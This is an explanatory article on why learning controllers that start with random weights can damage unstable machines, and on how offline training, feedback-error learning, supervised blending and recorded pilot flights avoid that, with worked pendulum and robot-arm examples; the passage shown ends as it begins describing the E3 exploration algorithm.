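# Why a learning controller that starts from random behaviour can damage its machine, and how offline training and other methods prevent it

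## Why a controller's first outputs can break the machine

A controller is a device or program that steers a physical system towards some desired behaviour. Control engineers call the physical system the plant, whether it is an aircraft, a robot arm or a chemical works. They call the desired behaviour the reference signal, which might be a path for the arm or a temperature for a room. Most controllers work by feedback. Sensors measure what the plant is doing, the controller turns the measurements into a command, and the command changes the plant. This cycle often repeats tens or hundreds of times a second. A thermostat uses one measurement and one command. It compares the room's temperature with the setting and switches the heating on or off. The difference between the two temperatures is the tracking error.

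In most of industry, an engineer designs the controller from a mathematical model of the plant. *A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory* (Kretchmar, 2000), a doctoral dissertation on neural-network controllers, points out that the model only approximates the real plant, so an engineer who wants to be sure of safe operation has to settle for a cautious controller and give up some performance. A learning controller might recover that performance. It contains adjustable numbers, which an algorithm changes using data until the controller's commands improve. These numbers are usually the weights of a neural network, a function that multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a fixed curve and repeats the operation over one or more layers. Machine-learning researchers use the word "policy" for a controller, meaning the rule that turns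 measurements into commands.

In supervised learning, the algorithm receives examples of inputs paired with correct outputs and fits a function to them. For a controller, the correct output, or teaching signal, is the right command for a given situation. In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies correct commands. The learner tries actions, receives a score called the reward for their results, and becomes more likely to repeat well-rewarded actions. To find out anything new, it must try some actions whose results are uncertain, which is called exploration. Either kind of learning is online when the learner's own commands drive the plant while it learns, and offline when it learns from recorded or simulated data without controlling the plant.

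A controller that learns online needs starting values for its network's weights, and programmers normally draw them at random. The untrained network's first commands therefore bear no relation to the task. It may push left when the machine needs a push to the right, or call for full power when nothing is wrong. Zhang, Balkcom and Li (2019) remark in *Towards Physically Safe Reinforcement Learning under Supervision* that such early outputs "can be unreasonable and lead to catastrophic failures". Kretchmar imagines a reinforcement learner at the controls of a helicopter, which "may crash thousands, even tens of thousands of helicopters" before it learns to fly one. That figure is an illustration, not a measurement.

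### A pendulum with a random controller

A broomstick balanced on the palm is the usual teaching example of an unstable plant, a system that moves away from the desired state unless something corrects it. Stein used it in the 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*, and the printed version (Stein, 2003) explains why a short stick is harder to balance than a long one. If all the mass is at the tip, the stick's tilt from upright grows exponentially at a rate equal to the square root of g/L, where g is the acceleration of gravity and L is the stick's length, so a shorter stick falls faster.

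Take a stick 1 m long. Near upright, its motion follows the equation

angle″ = 9.8 × angle + u

Here *angle* is the tilt from vertical in radians, *angle′* is the speed at which the tilt changes, *angle″* is its acceleration, and *u* is the acceleration that the motor adds on command. The 9.8 is g/L. Its positive sign makes the plant unstable: the further the stick leans, the harder gravity pulls it over. Let the controller be

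u = −k × angle − d × angle′

which is about the smallest neural network possible, with two inputs, one output and two weights. Putting this into the equation of motion gives

angle″ = −(k − 9.8) × angle − d × angle′

The stick behaves like a weight on a spring with a damper. When k exceeds 9.8, the controller's push back towards upright is stronger than gravity. When d is positive, the controller resists movement, so the swings die away. The stick stays up only if both conditions hold. If k is too small, it topples, and if k is large enough but d is negative, its swings grow until it hits something.

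Now draw both weights at random, uniformly between −20 and 20. About a quarter of the draws put k above 9.8 (10.2 out of a range of 40) and half put d above zero, so some 13% of the controllers are stable. The other 87% drop the stick, and most do it fast. Starting at rest from a tilt of 1 degree, with no control at all, the model gives a tilt of cosh(3.13 t) degrees after t seconds, where 3.13 is the square root of 9.8. That passes 45 degrees after 1.4 seconds. The controller u = +10 × angle pushes in the direction of the fall and gets there in 1.0 seconds. In the worst corner of the range, with both weights at −20, the fall takes 0.3 seconds. (The equation slightly overstates gravity's pull at large tilts, where the true term is the sine of the angle, so a real stick would take a moment longer.)

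At 50 samples a second, the controller u = +10 × angle leaves about 50 samples to learn from, and they are poor data because the command is always ten times the angle. The effects of gravity and the motor therefore stay in the same proportion throughout the recording. A learner that starts without a value for either effect can calculate their combined effect, 19.8 times the angle, but not the motor's share. To separate the two, it would have to explore by varying its commands during the one second in which the stick is falling.

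A search that kept trying random controllers until one worked would drop the stick about seven times, on average, before the first success, and seven broomsticks cost little. Real learning algorithms do better than random search because they adjust the weights after each failure, but real machines also have more that can go wrong. If four sticks each had their own random pair of weights, all four would stay up in only about one draw out of 3,800.

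Programmers can start the output weights close to zero, so that the first commands are tiny. This is a sensible precaution on a plant that is stable without control. On an unstable plant, a zero command is also harmful, because it leads to the 1.4-second fall. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that smaller actions may not make training safer when the task is to stabilize a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four propellers. The risk depends on the plant as much as on the learner. A stick that hangs down from its pivot is safe with the motor off, but without friction, the same random draw would still give a stable controller only 37% of the time.

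Small deviations grow faster in some aircraft than in the stick. According to Stein, the X-29, a research aeroplane with forward-swept wings, has an unstable rate of up to 6 per second in some flight conditions, which makes flying it by hand comparable to balancing a stick one foot long. At that rate, a small deviation doubles about every 0.12 seconds.

### How a bad command does damage

The most obvious danger is collision. An arm can swing into a table, its own base or a person, and a flying machine can crash into the ground. A random controller can also overload the machine without hitting anything. It can reverse its command from one sample to the next, jolting the gears and joints fifty times a second, or make two motors pull against each other. Each command may be within the motor's rated range even when the sequence of commands damages the mechanism.

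Instability is a property of the plant and the controller together, and it can turn moderate commands into violent motion. Kretchmar roughly defines a system as stable if, for a steady reference signal, the commands and the plant's response stay finite and settle down. An unstable system can damage equipment and injure people, and Kretchmar argues that even a moment of instability is unacceptable in most physical plants. Controllers designed by people can also be unstable. A prototype of the Saab Gripen fighter, whose controller did no learning, crashed on landing in February 1989, on one of its first test flights. Stein cites press reports that blamed the control laws, which became unstable when the control surfaces could not move as fast as the commands required. The pilot had minor injuries and the aircraft was a loss.

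Heat and wear build up more slowly, and they can cause damage even when no single command is harmful. A motor that pushes against a stop draws current without moving, and the current heats the motor. Engineers therefore sometimes focus on keeping a temperature within safe limits. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) mentions earlier work that did this for an engine. Wear can occur even when the machine moves successfully. The walking robot in *The Open Ant* (2026) gradually wore holes in its feet while it learned.

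The last way a controller can damage its machine is harder to see, because failure can become unavoidable before anything has broken. Heim and colleagues distinguish failure states, such as a crash, from states that have not failed yet but from which every course of action leads to failure. Their toy example is a spaceship that hovers at one of five heights, with limited thruster power and gravity that is stronger closer to the ground. At the lowest height, the ship has crashed. At the second, it is still flying but can no longer avoid the crash. At the third, only one of the available actions will save it, and it can never climb back to the upper heights. A learner that treats only the crash as a mistake will look for the error one step too late.

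Every motor has limits, so the pendulum has states from which no command can bring it back upright. Suppose that the command u cannot exceed 2 in either direction. Gravity's pull on the stick reaches 2 at a tilt of 11.7 degrees, so if the stick starts at rest at a larger tilt, even full effort in the right direction cannot bring it back. If the stick is already falling, it can recover only if its tilt in degrees, plus its outward speed in degrees per second divided by 3.13, is below 11.7. A stick only 5 degrees from upright but falling at 25 degrees per second therefore cannot recover. Stein states the general rule that, with commands of limited size, a controller can stabilise an unstable plant only within some region around the desired state.

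A very common precaution is to use action bounds, which are fixed limits on the size of a command or on how fast it may change. Bounds protect gears and motors from a learner's random commands, but on an unstable plant they also shrink the range of states from which any controller can recover.

### A bad score and an irreversible loss

Learning by trial and error has had great success in games such as those on the Atari, where a disastrous move only loses points or damages the agent inside the game, and the next game starts afresh. In the physical world, a bad choice may destroy the agent or trap it in a state it cannot leave. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses this contrast to explain the safe exploration problem, which is how to ensure that exploratory actions do not lead to harmful or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh what the learner gains from exploring.

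Reinforcement learning normally maximises the expected reward, which is an average over many attempts, so better results later can make up for a large early loss. This assumes that the machine survives the early loss. Adding a large negative reward for crashing doesn't help much, because a learner that starts with no other information has to crash before the penalty can influence its weights.

That order of events does no harm in a simulator, because anything the controller breaks while learning is simulated. *OopsieVerse* (2026), a set of simulated robot-manipulation tasks, measures damage to objects separately from success at the task. When that damage was penalised, a policy that learned from scratch to place a plate did so safely more than 80% of the time.

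Common exploration rules don't account for this distinction. Epsilon-greedy, one of the simplest, usually takes the action with the best record but takes a random one with a small fixed probability. R-max treats untried actions as promising until experience shows otherwise. Amodei and colleagues point out that neither rule is designed to avoid dangerous situations, and they suspect that more purposeful exploration, which follows one plan for longer, could do more harm than random jitter. The pendulum example supports their suspicion. Suppose it starts upright and at rest, with commands limited to 2. If the sign of a full-strength command changes at random every fiftieth of a second, the pushes partly cancel, and the typical tilt after half a second is about 4 degrees. If the sign stays the same for the whole half second, the tilt reaches 17.5 degrees and the controller can no longer keep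 the stick from falling.

Engineers can add a safety filter, a separate mechanism that checks each command and changes or replaces any that would lead to failure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a learning helicopter with a fixed rule that overrides the policy and makes it climb whenever the ground is too close. According to the paper, this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers have thought of all of them, which is less likely for a learner that runs a power grid. The controller can also explore in a simulator first. Running the resulting policy on a physical machine is called sim-to-real transfer. A person can approve risky actions, but is too slow to review fifty decisions a second.

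Zhang and colleagues blend the learner's command with that of an existing controller. They give the existing controller nearly all the weight at first and reduce its share as the results improve. On a simulated lunar lander, performance dropped sharply once that share fell below 47%, and they needed another network, trained in advance for the next reduction, to smooth the transition. Some crashes remained, which they suspect came from imperfections in the existing controller.

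The problem is still open for machines that learn while operating, a decade after Amodei and colleagues described it. *SafeExplorer* (2026) presents a method in which a recovery controller intervenes during training, and reports fewer falls in experiments run entirely in simulation. The method relies on a hand-designed safe region and a recovery controller that can itself fail, and the paper states that the method does not replace emergency stops, human supervision or formal validation.

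### Why correct commands allow learning offline

All of these measures let the learner act and try to limit the consequences. Supervised learning can prevent the danger from arising because of how the algorithm computes its error.

Suppose a competent controller for the pendulum exists, with k = 20 and d = 6, and a recording shows the stick at rest with a tilt of 2 degrees. The competent command in that situation is −40 degrees per second squared. Given the same measurements, an untrained network might produce +20. The algorithm calculates an error of 60 and changes the weights to make it smaller. The recording contains everything the algorithm needs, and the correct command doesn't depend on the network's output, so the algorithm can find the error without anyone sending the +20 to a motor.

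A learning controller can train without controlling the machine. A person or an existing controller runs the machine while a computer records measurements and commands, and the learner trains on the recordings afterwards. Its outputs may be absurd for the first thousand rounds of training without affecting the machine. The learner can also run alongside another controller. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) describes a design that pairs a neural controller with a simpler, safer baseline. While the baseline is in control, the system can sample what the network would have done and use those samples to retrain the network.

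A trial-and-error learner cannot do the same with the +20, because it gets a reward for a command only after sending it. Even after the stick falls, the low score does not show that −40 would have been right. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, compare this to walking about with a mobile phone in search of a signal. Each reading rates the spot where the caller is standing but does not show where the best spot is. In the supervised version of the task, somebody would tell the caller where reception is good at a set of example places.

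Barto and Dietterich argue that a learner logically has to try bad actions, because it cannot tell which of two actions is better by examining only one. Control engineers met the same difficulty in the 1960s and called it dual control. When a controller has to identify an unfamiliar plant while also running it well, the commands that provide the most information about the plant are often not the ones that perform best. Barto and Dietterich note that supervised learning does not involve this conflict unless the learner can choose its own training examples.

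Supervised learning can also take place online, with the half-trained network driving the machine, and its early outputs are then as dangerous as those of any other half-trained controller. Reinforcement learning can work offline from recorded actions and rewards, as long as the recordings contain actions close to those it ends up recommending. Offline training protects the machine because the learner does not control it during training, which is easy to arrange when the correct commands are available.

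### What offline training needs and what it leaves open

Offline training needs recordings of the plant's behaviour, which must be made without damaging the plant. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, points out that an unstable plant cannot run freely during recording, so a baseline controller has to hold it steady throughout.

The baseline controller reacts to every gust and bump, so commands and disturbances rise and fall together in the recording, and the network may learn traces of the disturbances along with the behaviour of the plant. A baseline that works well also produces uninformative data. If the pendulum never leaves the upright position, the recorded angle, speed and command are all zero, and any values of k and d fit them. Two noiseless samples with different ratios of tilt to speed, however, would be enough to calculate both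 of the competent controller's weights.

Supervised learning also needs the correct commands. Kretchmar regards this as the main obstacle to using it in control, because it is easy to see that a plant has strayed from its reference but often extremely hard to work out which command would have prevented it. One solution is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy by supervised learning on the recorded situations and commands of an expert that already controls the plant well. The expert may be a person or an existing controller that requires too many resources to use everywhere. Another solution is to compute the commands. *Offline Supervised Learning V.S. Online Direct Policy Optimization* (2022) describes networks that fit the solutions of a numerical optimiser. The optimiser finds the best sequence of commands from each of many starting points, which is much easier than finding a general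 feedback rule directly.

A perfect copy of an existing controller performs no better than the original and repeats its mistakes. *Neural Simplex Architecture* warns that a network retrained on the commands of its cautious baseline may lose performance, because it learns to imitate that caution. Kretchmar suggests first training the network offline to copy the original, so that it makes reasonable decisions from the moment it takes control, and then using reinforcement learning to improve on it. Reinforcement learning brings back exploration, but from a far better starting point than random behaviour.

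A small error on the recordings also does not guarantee that the network will control the plant well. Supervised learning theory assumes that new situations come from the same source as the training data. A controller violates this assumption because its commands affect which situations come next, and a slight error can move the plant into a situation that no recording covers. The difference between the situations in the training data and those that the trained controller meets is called distribution shift.

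Lippi tested the effect on a simulated joint that is unstable and has a cubic term, a force that grows with the cube of the angle. An ordinary feedback controller moved the joint through small swings of 0.3 radians for 150 samples. The cubic term is little more than 1% of the linear term at that angle, but would be 57% at 2 radians, an angle absent from the recordings. A network with eight hidden units learned to predict what the simple model had missed, with a mean squared error of 0.0001 on the training data. Lippi then froze the weights, added the network's correction to the feedback controller's command, and set much larger swings as the target. The joint diverged in 64 of 100 runs.

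Part of that failure rate is due to the test, which enlarged the task as well as closing the loop. The machine being controlled was also only a single simulated joint. In the 36 runs that stayed bounded, the network reduced the average tracking error to 0.12, from 0.20 with the feedback controller alone. The error fell to 0.004 when the network kept learning in small, limited steps while the feedback controller kept the joint stable, but it rose to 19 with a faster learning rate and no limit on the steps.

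## Robot arms that learned beside an ordinary feedback controller

In Lippi's simulation, the network that did best continued learning while a feedback controller kept the joint stable. Mitsuo Kawato, who studied how the brain controls movement, and colleagues in Japan had used this arrangement on industrial robot arms in the late 1980s. They wanted to solve a problem with the teaching signal, and their solution also protected the arm.

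### Motion error and command error

The reference signal for a robot arm gives the angle each joint should have at each moment. But to train a network by supervised learning, an engineer needs to know the torque (turning force) each motor should apply. Kawato (1990), in *Optimization and Learning in Neural Networks*, compares the difficulty to teaching a child to speak. Parents can let the child hear the right sound, but they cannot show which nerve fibres should fire to produce it.

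*Neural Network Control for a Closed-Loop System Using Feedback-Error-Learning* (Gomi and Kawato, 1993) distinguishes the performance error from the command error. The performance error is the tracking error, which sensors can measure whenever the arm moves. The command error is the difference between the correct command and the one the controller sent. Training needs the command error, because the weights determine commands, but calculating it requires knowing the correct command. *Direct Control and Coordination Using Neural Networks* (Cui and Shin, 1993) describes the same obstacle for backpropagation, the standard training method, which works backwards from the error in a network's output, here the command, to find how much each weight contributed.

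The performance error is a poor substitute for the error in the motor commands. If a forearm is 2 degrees too low, its motor may need to supply a little more torque when the hand is empty and a lot more when it is loaded. The error may also come from the shoulder motor, because moving the upper arm swings the forearm, or from a command sent a quarter of a second earlier.

### Inverse models and forward models

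One way to avoid this problem is to collect correct commands from movements the arm has already made. A computer records the torques sent to the motors and the motions that followed. Each recorded torque is a correct one for the motion it produced, so a network can learn the relation in reverse, with the motion as input and the torque as output. Its command error is the recorded torque minus its own. After training, the network receives a desired motion and calculates a torque for it. Researchers call this direct inverse modelling. The training is offline, so something else has to move the arm for the recordings.

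Kawato points out that this method may never achieve a particular target motion, however long the training lasts. The algorithm reduces the error on the recorded motions, and the target may not be among them. Kawato (1989), in *Neural Network Models for Formation and Control of Multi-joint Arm Trajectory*, adds that a method with separate phases for learning and control cannot cope with changes in the arm's dynamics. Both papers also object that the brain would have to switch the network's input from actual to desired motions without disturbing the connections. This is a problem for a theory of the brain, but an engineer can make the switch in software.

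The method has more trouble with arms that can reach the same point in more than one posture. For example, an arm with two half-metre links can reach a target 87 cm from the shoulder with its elbow bent 60 degrees to either side. If half of the recordings show each posture, a network that minimises the squared error will learn their average, which is a straight arm. The hand will then be 13 cm beyond the target, even though every recording was correct.

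Psaltis, Sideris and Yamamura, at the California Institute of Technology, called this reverse training general learning. They proposed a further stage, specialised learning, in which the network drives the plant towards the motions the user wants and the algorithm uses the performance error to correct the weights. The correction depends on how a small change in the command affects the motion, which an engineer can estimate by varying the command slightly and measuring the result. Doing general learning first gives the network a reasonable starting point. Yamamura went on to study, in *Neural network control and an optoelectronic implementation* (1992), how networks could learn the commands for a simulated two-link arm.

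Michael Jordan, a cognitive scientist, used a second network to convert the performance error into a command error. This network, the forward model, learns to predict the motion from the command. If u is the command, z the resulting motion and z\* the desired motion, the algorithm changes each weight w of the controller in proportion to

(z\* − z) × (∂z/∂u) × (∂u/∂w)

The first factor is the performance error, which sensors measure. The last is the effect of the weight on the command, which the algorithm can calculate from the controller network. The middle factor is the effect of the command on the motion, which is not known in advance, so the algorithm estimates it by backpropagating through the forward model.

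Jordan and Jacobs, in *Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling*, note that the forward model can often learn separately from the controller, because it depends only on the plant. Recordings are then enough to train it. In their own simulation of a pole balanced on a cart, however, the only information about performance was a signal that the pole had fallen too far or the cart had reached the end of its track. The forward model learned to predict how soon this would happen, and the controller's weights changed to postpone it. The time of failure depends on what the controller does next, so the two networks had to learn together while the controller drove the cart.

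Jordan and Jacobs ran 20 simulations from random weights. The controller learned to balance the pole in 18 and got stuck in the other two. Their learning curves extend to about 30,000 failures, which is far too many for a real machine. They also tested 10,000 combinations of weights from a region that included all the solutions they had found, and only 15 could balance the pole.

After each failure, they restarted the simulation from a random position instead of the usual upright one. They argued that a reset button implies that a controller able to stabilise the system already exists. In a laboratory, that controller may be a person who picks up the pole.

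### The feedback command as a teaching signal

Kawato's method, feedback-error learning, starts with such a controller. An ordinary feedback controller and a network both send commands to the arm, and the motors receive the sum:

u = u_fb + u_net

The feedback controller calculates its part from the performance error:

u_fb = K_P × (desired angle − actual angle) + K_D × (desired speed − actual speed)

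K_P and K_D are fixed numbers called gains, and some versions add a term for acceleration. The network receives only the desired motion and calculates a torque from it in advance. Its weights change according to

change in w = η × u_fb × ∂u_net/∂w

where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the steps. Ordinary supervised learning would have the correct command minus u_net in place of u_fb. The feedback command can stand in for this unknown difference because the feedback controller already turns errors in motion into torques. If the arm lags, the controller adds torque in the direction of the movement, which also indicates that the network supplied too little.

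Kawato justifies the substitution by comparing it with Newton's method, which solves equations by repeated correction. An exact Newton step would multiply the errors in position, speed and acceleration by factors that represent the arm's stiffness, viscosity and inertia. These factors change with the arm's posture, and the learner doesn't know them. The feedback controller uses fixed positive gains instead, so each correction is approximate. Many corrections in roughly the right direction can still reach the solution.

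Suppose a forearm needs 10 newton-metres of torque to stay horizontal, and K_P is 100 newton-metres per radian. With the feedback controller alone, the arm must sag by 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees, before the controller supplies that torque. The smallest possible network to add has one weight, whose value is the network's torque. The weight starts at zero, and each time the arm settles, the algorithm adds 0.3 times the feedback torque to it, without using the correct torque as a training target. After one update, the network supplies 3 newton-metres and the feedback controller 7, and the sag is 4.0 degrees. After ten updates, the feedback controller supplies 0.28 newton-metres, and the sag is 0.16 degrees.

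The feedback controller responds only to errors, so its share of the torque shrinks as the network removes them, and learning slows down by itself. If someone puts a load in the hand, the arm sags again, the feedback controller supplies the missing torque, and the network starts to learn to supply it.

The network also learns to supply torque before an error occurs, whereas the feedback controller can add it only afterwards. A network trained by behaviour cloning would instead copy the controller, including the way it lets the arm sag. Because the feedback controller gives a single command for each error, the network doesn't average between two ways of reaching the same point.

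### Results on real arms

The best-known experiment used a PUMA 260, a small industrial arm made by Kawasaki and Unimate. Kawato reports that the arm repeated a 6-second movement 300 times over 30 minutes. The tracking error and the feedback torque fell sharply, and the arm also improved at a faster and quite different movement that it had not practised.

That network's inputs passed through nonlinear functions that the researchers had derived from an idealised mechanical model of the arm, so it only had to learn how much of each function to use. They later used a three-layer network that included no information about the arm's structure. It also learned, but Kawato is more cautious about how well its learning carried over to other movements.

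*Learning Trajectory and Force Control of an Artificial Muscle Arm*, by Katayama and Kawato, describes a harder test. The arm had five degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) and 16 rubber actuators driven by compressed air. The actuators pulled against each other like human muscles, so many combinations of tension could hold a joint at the same angle. A conventional feedback controller could move the arm, but the motion lagged behind the reference signal.

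Katayama and Kawato added two networks, one that learned while the arm was still and another that learned while it moved. Learning finished after about 2,000 iterations, and the networks could then guide a slow movement accurately without the feedback controller. They tested slow movements on hardware but fast ones only in computer simulations.

### Bad initial weights and pre-training

Feedback-error learning is online, so if the network's weights are random, the feedback controller has to compensate for them.

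In the forearm example, suppose the network's torque starts anywhere between −20 and 20 newton-metres. At −20, the arm sags 17 degrees before the feedback controller supplies the 30 newton-metres needed to hold it up. At +20, the arm settles 5.7 degrees too high. It may overshoot these positions before it comes to rest. A 17-degree sag is much better than a fall, but it could still drive the hand into a table. The feedback controller can also compensate only if it and the motor have torque to spare. If the controller could supply no more than 25 newton-metres, the arm would drop when the network's torque was −20.

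Pre-training avoids most of this. The network first learns by direct inverse modelling from recordings of the feedback controller moving the arm without the network. If the network's initial torque is 10% too low, the arm sags by 0.6 degrees when the network is connected, compared with up to 17 degrees with random weights. The recordings do not need to be perfect, because the network will continue to learn.

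Engineers used a similar sequence in the 1990s on a robot with five degrees of freedom. They already had a fuzzy controller, which chooses commands by applying graded rules such as "if the error is large and growing, push hard". They trained a network offline on the controller's recorded inputs and outputs, then let the network control the robot and adjust its weights online. The network reached the required tracking accuracy after 15 online runs.

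Random weights are more dangerous if the network also receives the measured position and speed, because it can then react to the arm's movements and amplify them. A network that receives only the desired motion can push the arm off course, but it cannot amplify the arm's movements in this way as long as its weights stay fixed. The competent controller for the 1-metre broomstick, for example, had gains of 20 for the angle and 6 for the speed. If a random network is added beside it, with both weights drawn from the range −20 to 20 as before, the combined controller is stable for about 49% of the draws, compared with 13% for the random network alone. In the other half, the stick would fall unless learning corrected the weights in time. If the range is −5 to 5, every draw is stable, because the network cannot cancel enough of the feedback controller's push or damping to make the stick fall.

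Gomi and Kawato extended feedback-error learning to networks of this kind, again using a conventional controller to keep the plant stable during learning. In one version, the network receives the measured position, speed and acceleration, and its error is the total command minus its own output. Direct inverse modelling uses the same error, but here the network learns while helping to drive the plant.

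The researchers tested the method on a simulated pendulum with friction. The ordinary controller, designed for a simplified pendulum without friction, did not produce the intended motion. After 80 simulated seconds of learning, the weights had approached their ideal values and the pendulum's response matched the design. During learning, the researchers applied random disturbances to the pendulum to make the data more informative. The feedback controller let them do this without losing control of the pendulum.

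### When a stable controller is a bad teacher

A feedback controller that can hold the arm may still give a bad teaching signal. Learning creates a second loop, in which the feedback command changes the weights, which change the motion, which in turn changes the feedback command. Corrections that arrive too late can make the arm's swings larger.

Nakanishi and Schaal (2004), in *Feedback error learning and nonlinear adaptive control*, give a condition for a class of systems with one command, one output and second-order dynamics, such as a single joint:

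K_D² > K_P

A short calculation shows where it comes from. Let m be the missing torque, meaning the torque that the motion requires minus the network's torque. For a joint with an inertia of 1, the tracking error e follows

e″ + K_D × e′ + K_P × e = m

and the teaching signal is u_fb = K_P × e + K_D × e′. If m oscillates at a frequency ω, the part of u_fb that is in step with m is proportional to

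K_P² + (K_D² − K_P) × ω²

When K_D² is greater than K_P, this is positive at every frequency, so the weights move in the right direction on average. Otherwise it becomes negative at high frequencies, and the algorithm makes the network worse at compensating for fast movements.

The competent broomstick controller meets the condition, since K_D² is 6² = 36 and K_P is 20. With K_D reduced to 4, it would still balance the stick on its own. But K_D² would then be 16, which is less than K_P, and the network would learn the wrong thing from the controller's commands during oscillations faster than 10 radians per second, or about 1.6 swings per second. In effect, the condition requires enough damping. An engineer who tests only whether the arm stays up could miss the problem until the network starts to learn.

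Delays make it harder to keep the teaching signal synchronised. In *Stability of Feedback Error Learning Method for General Plants with Time Delay*, Miyamura and Kimura analyse linear plants whose measurements arrive late. They derive an upper limit on the learning rate with the delay in its denominator, so a longer delay lowers the limit. In their simulation, measurements arrived 50 steps late, learning began at step 700, and the error then went to zero.

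Their proof requires a known delay and a plant whose inverse is stable, so that the command needed for a given motion does not grow without limit. They also assume at first that the plant is stable without control, which they call rather restrictive and later relax. More generally, the analysis requires the loop to be "strictly positive real", meaning that the teaching signal stays in step with the missing command. In *SPR Condition Establishment by Filter Design of Feedback Error Learning Control*, Imahayashi, Han and colleagues (2020) design a filter to meet this requirement, but they still assume that the feedback controller stabilises the loop.

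### How good the existing controller must be

One objection to feedback-error learning is that it assumes much of what it is supposed to achieve. In *Coordinate Transformation Learning of Hand Position Feedback Controller*, Oyama and Tachi criticize it for requiring an accurate feedback controller to exist already.

The feedback controller does not seem to have needed to be accurate in the experiments with joint angles. On the rubber-muscle arm, it lagged behind the reference, and the networks still learned from it. The controller does have to keep the arm stable, push in the right direction and have enough damping. These requirements are modest for an industrial arm, because engineers know how to design such controllers and the network can remove the remaining error.

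The objection is stronger when a camera measures the error. If the hand appears 5 cm to the left of a cup, the feedback controller must calculate which joints to turn, and by how much, to move the hand right. That relation between the image and the joints is a large part of what the network was supposed to learn. Kawato's colleagues solved the problem for a PUMA arm with an extra joint by calculating the relation from the arm's known geometry.

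Oyama and Tachi tried to do without the existing controller. Their network made small random changes to the joint angles of a simulated three-joint arm, 70 cm long, and learned from whether the hand came closer to its target. Starting with random weights, it took over a million trials to reach an error of 2 cm and 20 million to reach an average error of 9 mm. At fifty trials a second, 20 million trials would take more than four and a half days of continuous movement. Comparing this with the 30 minutes on the PUMA gives a rough idea of how much time an existing controller saves, although the two tasks were different.

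### Handing over control gradually

In feedback-error learning the ordinary controller stays connected permanently, and its commands shrink only because the errors do. An engineer can also reduce its influence deliberately, as Zhang and colleagues did with their simulated lunar lander. Rosenstein and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning With Supervision by a Stable Controller*, call the existing controller a supervisor and send the arm a weighted average of two commands:

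a = k × a_E + (1 − k) × a_S

Here a_S is the supervisor's command and a_E is the learner's command with some random exploration added. The weight k runs from 0, where the supervisor has full control, to 1, where the learner does. It is 0 in unfamiliar positions, rises as the arm repeatedly visits similar positions, and slowly falls again where the arm seldom goes.

The same k determines how the learner's weights change. If a_A is the learner's command before the random part is added, each weight w changes in proportion to

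[k × δ × (a_E − a_A) + (1 − k) × (a_S − a_A)] × ∂a_A/∂w

The term with a_S is behaviour cloning, which moves the learner's command towards the supervisor's. The term with a_E is reinforcement learning. The number δ is positive if the result was better than expected and negative if it was worse, so the learner moves towards random variations that helped and away from those that did not. A separate learned function, the critic, estimates the expected result. At first its estimates are poor, and the learner learns from the supervisor. By the time k is large, the critic has been trained on enough movements to be useful.

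Rosenstein and Barto wanted the arm to move between two postures with as little effort as possible, measured as torque summed over time. Their supervisor moved every joint in a straight line to its goal, reliably but wastefully. With its help, the arm completed the task on the first trial, though they describe the task as virtually impossible for reinforcement learning alone. In simulations of a two-link arm, learning reduced the effort from 258 to about 228 newton-metre-seconds over 5,000 trials, with most of the improvement in the first 400.

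The next experiment used a real arm with seven joints, in five runs of 120 trials. Performance got worse for the first 10 to 20 trials. The learner initially commanded zero speed for every joint, and as k rose, giving this command more weight, the blend of the learner's and supervisor's commands became too slow. The arm therefore spent longer holding itself up against gravity. After 60 trials the blend was significantly better than the supervisor alone, and after 120 it used about 20% less effort, though the movement took slightly longer (4.34 seconds compared with 4.16).

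The early loss was harmless because a zero command made the arm hold its position. The commands were speeds, which a stable tracking controller turned into torques. The joints also had a speed limit of 0.75 radians per second. If the commands had set the torques directly, a zero command would have left the arm unsupported against gravity, and diluting the supervisor's commands could have dropped it.

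Blending also reduces the supervisor's ability to correct the learner's mistakes as k rises. At k = 0.9, the supervisor's command has only a tenth of the weight in the average. If the commands are added instead, the feedback controller can still respond to an error at full strength.

Residual learning again adds a network's output to a fixed controller's command. The fixed controller supplies most of the total, and the network learns a correction, called the residual. Engineers usually train the network by reinforcement learning, so they can include goals that a reference signal does not express, such as saving energy. If the network's output starts at zero, the machine first moves exactly as it would under the fixed controller alone, with no overshoot from random weights. Exploration then adds disturbances, which the engineer can keep small by limiting the correction.

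That limit also restricts what the network can achieve. If the network in the forearm example may supply at most 5 of the 10 newton-metres, the feedback controller must supply the other 5, and the arm sags by 2.9 degrees however long the network learns. A wider limit would let the network remove the sag, but would also let an untrained network push the arm further off course. Pre-training reduces this risk because the network starts near the right torque, so it can have a wider limit.

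## The Stanford helicopter: learning from a pilot's recorded flights

An ordinary feedback controller kept Kawato's robot arms under control while a network learned. In the mid-2000s nobody had such a controller for most helicopter aerobatics, but skilled pilots could fly the stunts by radio control. Pieter Abbeel, Andrew Ng and colleagues at Stanford University used recordings of these flights to make small helicopters fly the stunts by themselves.

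*Apprenticeship Learning For Helicopter Control*, the team's overview, calls helicopters "highly unstable". Garett Oku, one of the team's pilots, says in Discover's *Helicopters Learn to Fly Themselves by Studying an Expert Pilot*, "It always wants to just tip over and crash." A robot arm can stop and hold its position when something goes wrong, but a helicopter in mid-flip cannot. Its main rotor pushes only along its own axis, so when the nose points at the ground, no command can keep it from losing height. The controller has to keep the helicopter turning, then regain the height upside down with the thrust reversed.

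According to Abbeel, Coates and Ng in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, engineers also have no textbook model that accurately predicts a particular helicopter's response from its dimensions and specifications, so at least part of the model has to come from flight data. A crash would usually end the experiment, because the team's helicopters weighed about 5 kg and their blade tips moved at roughly 130 metres per second at the usual 1,700 turns a minute.

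### Exploring every unknown state

Reinforcement learning theory already had an algorithm that was proven to learn an unknown system. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, call it E3, for Explicit Explore or Exploit. It divides the system's behaviour into a finite number of states and keeps a table of what each action does in each state. In a state it has not visited often, it takes the action it has tried least there. Once it has tried every action in a state enough times, it counts that state as known.

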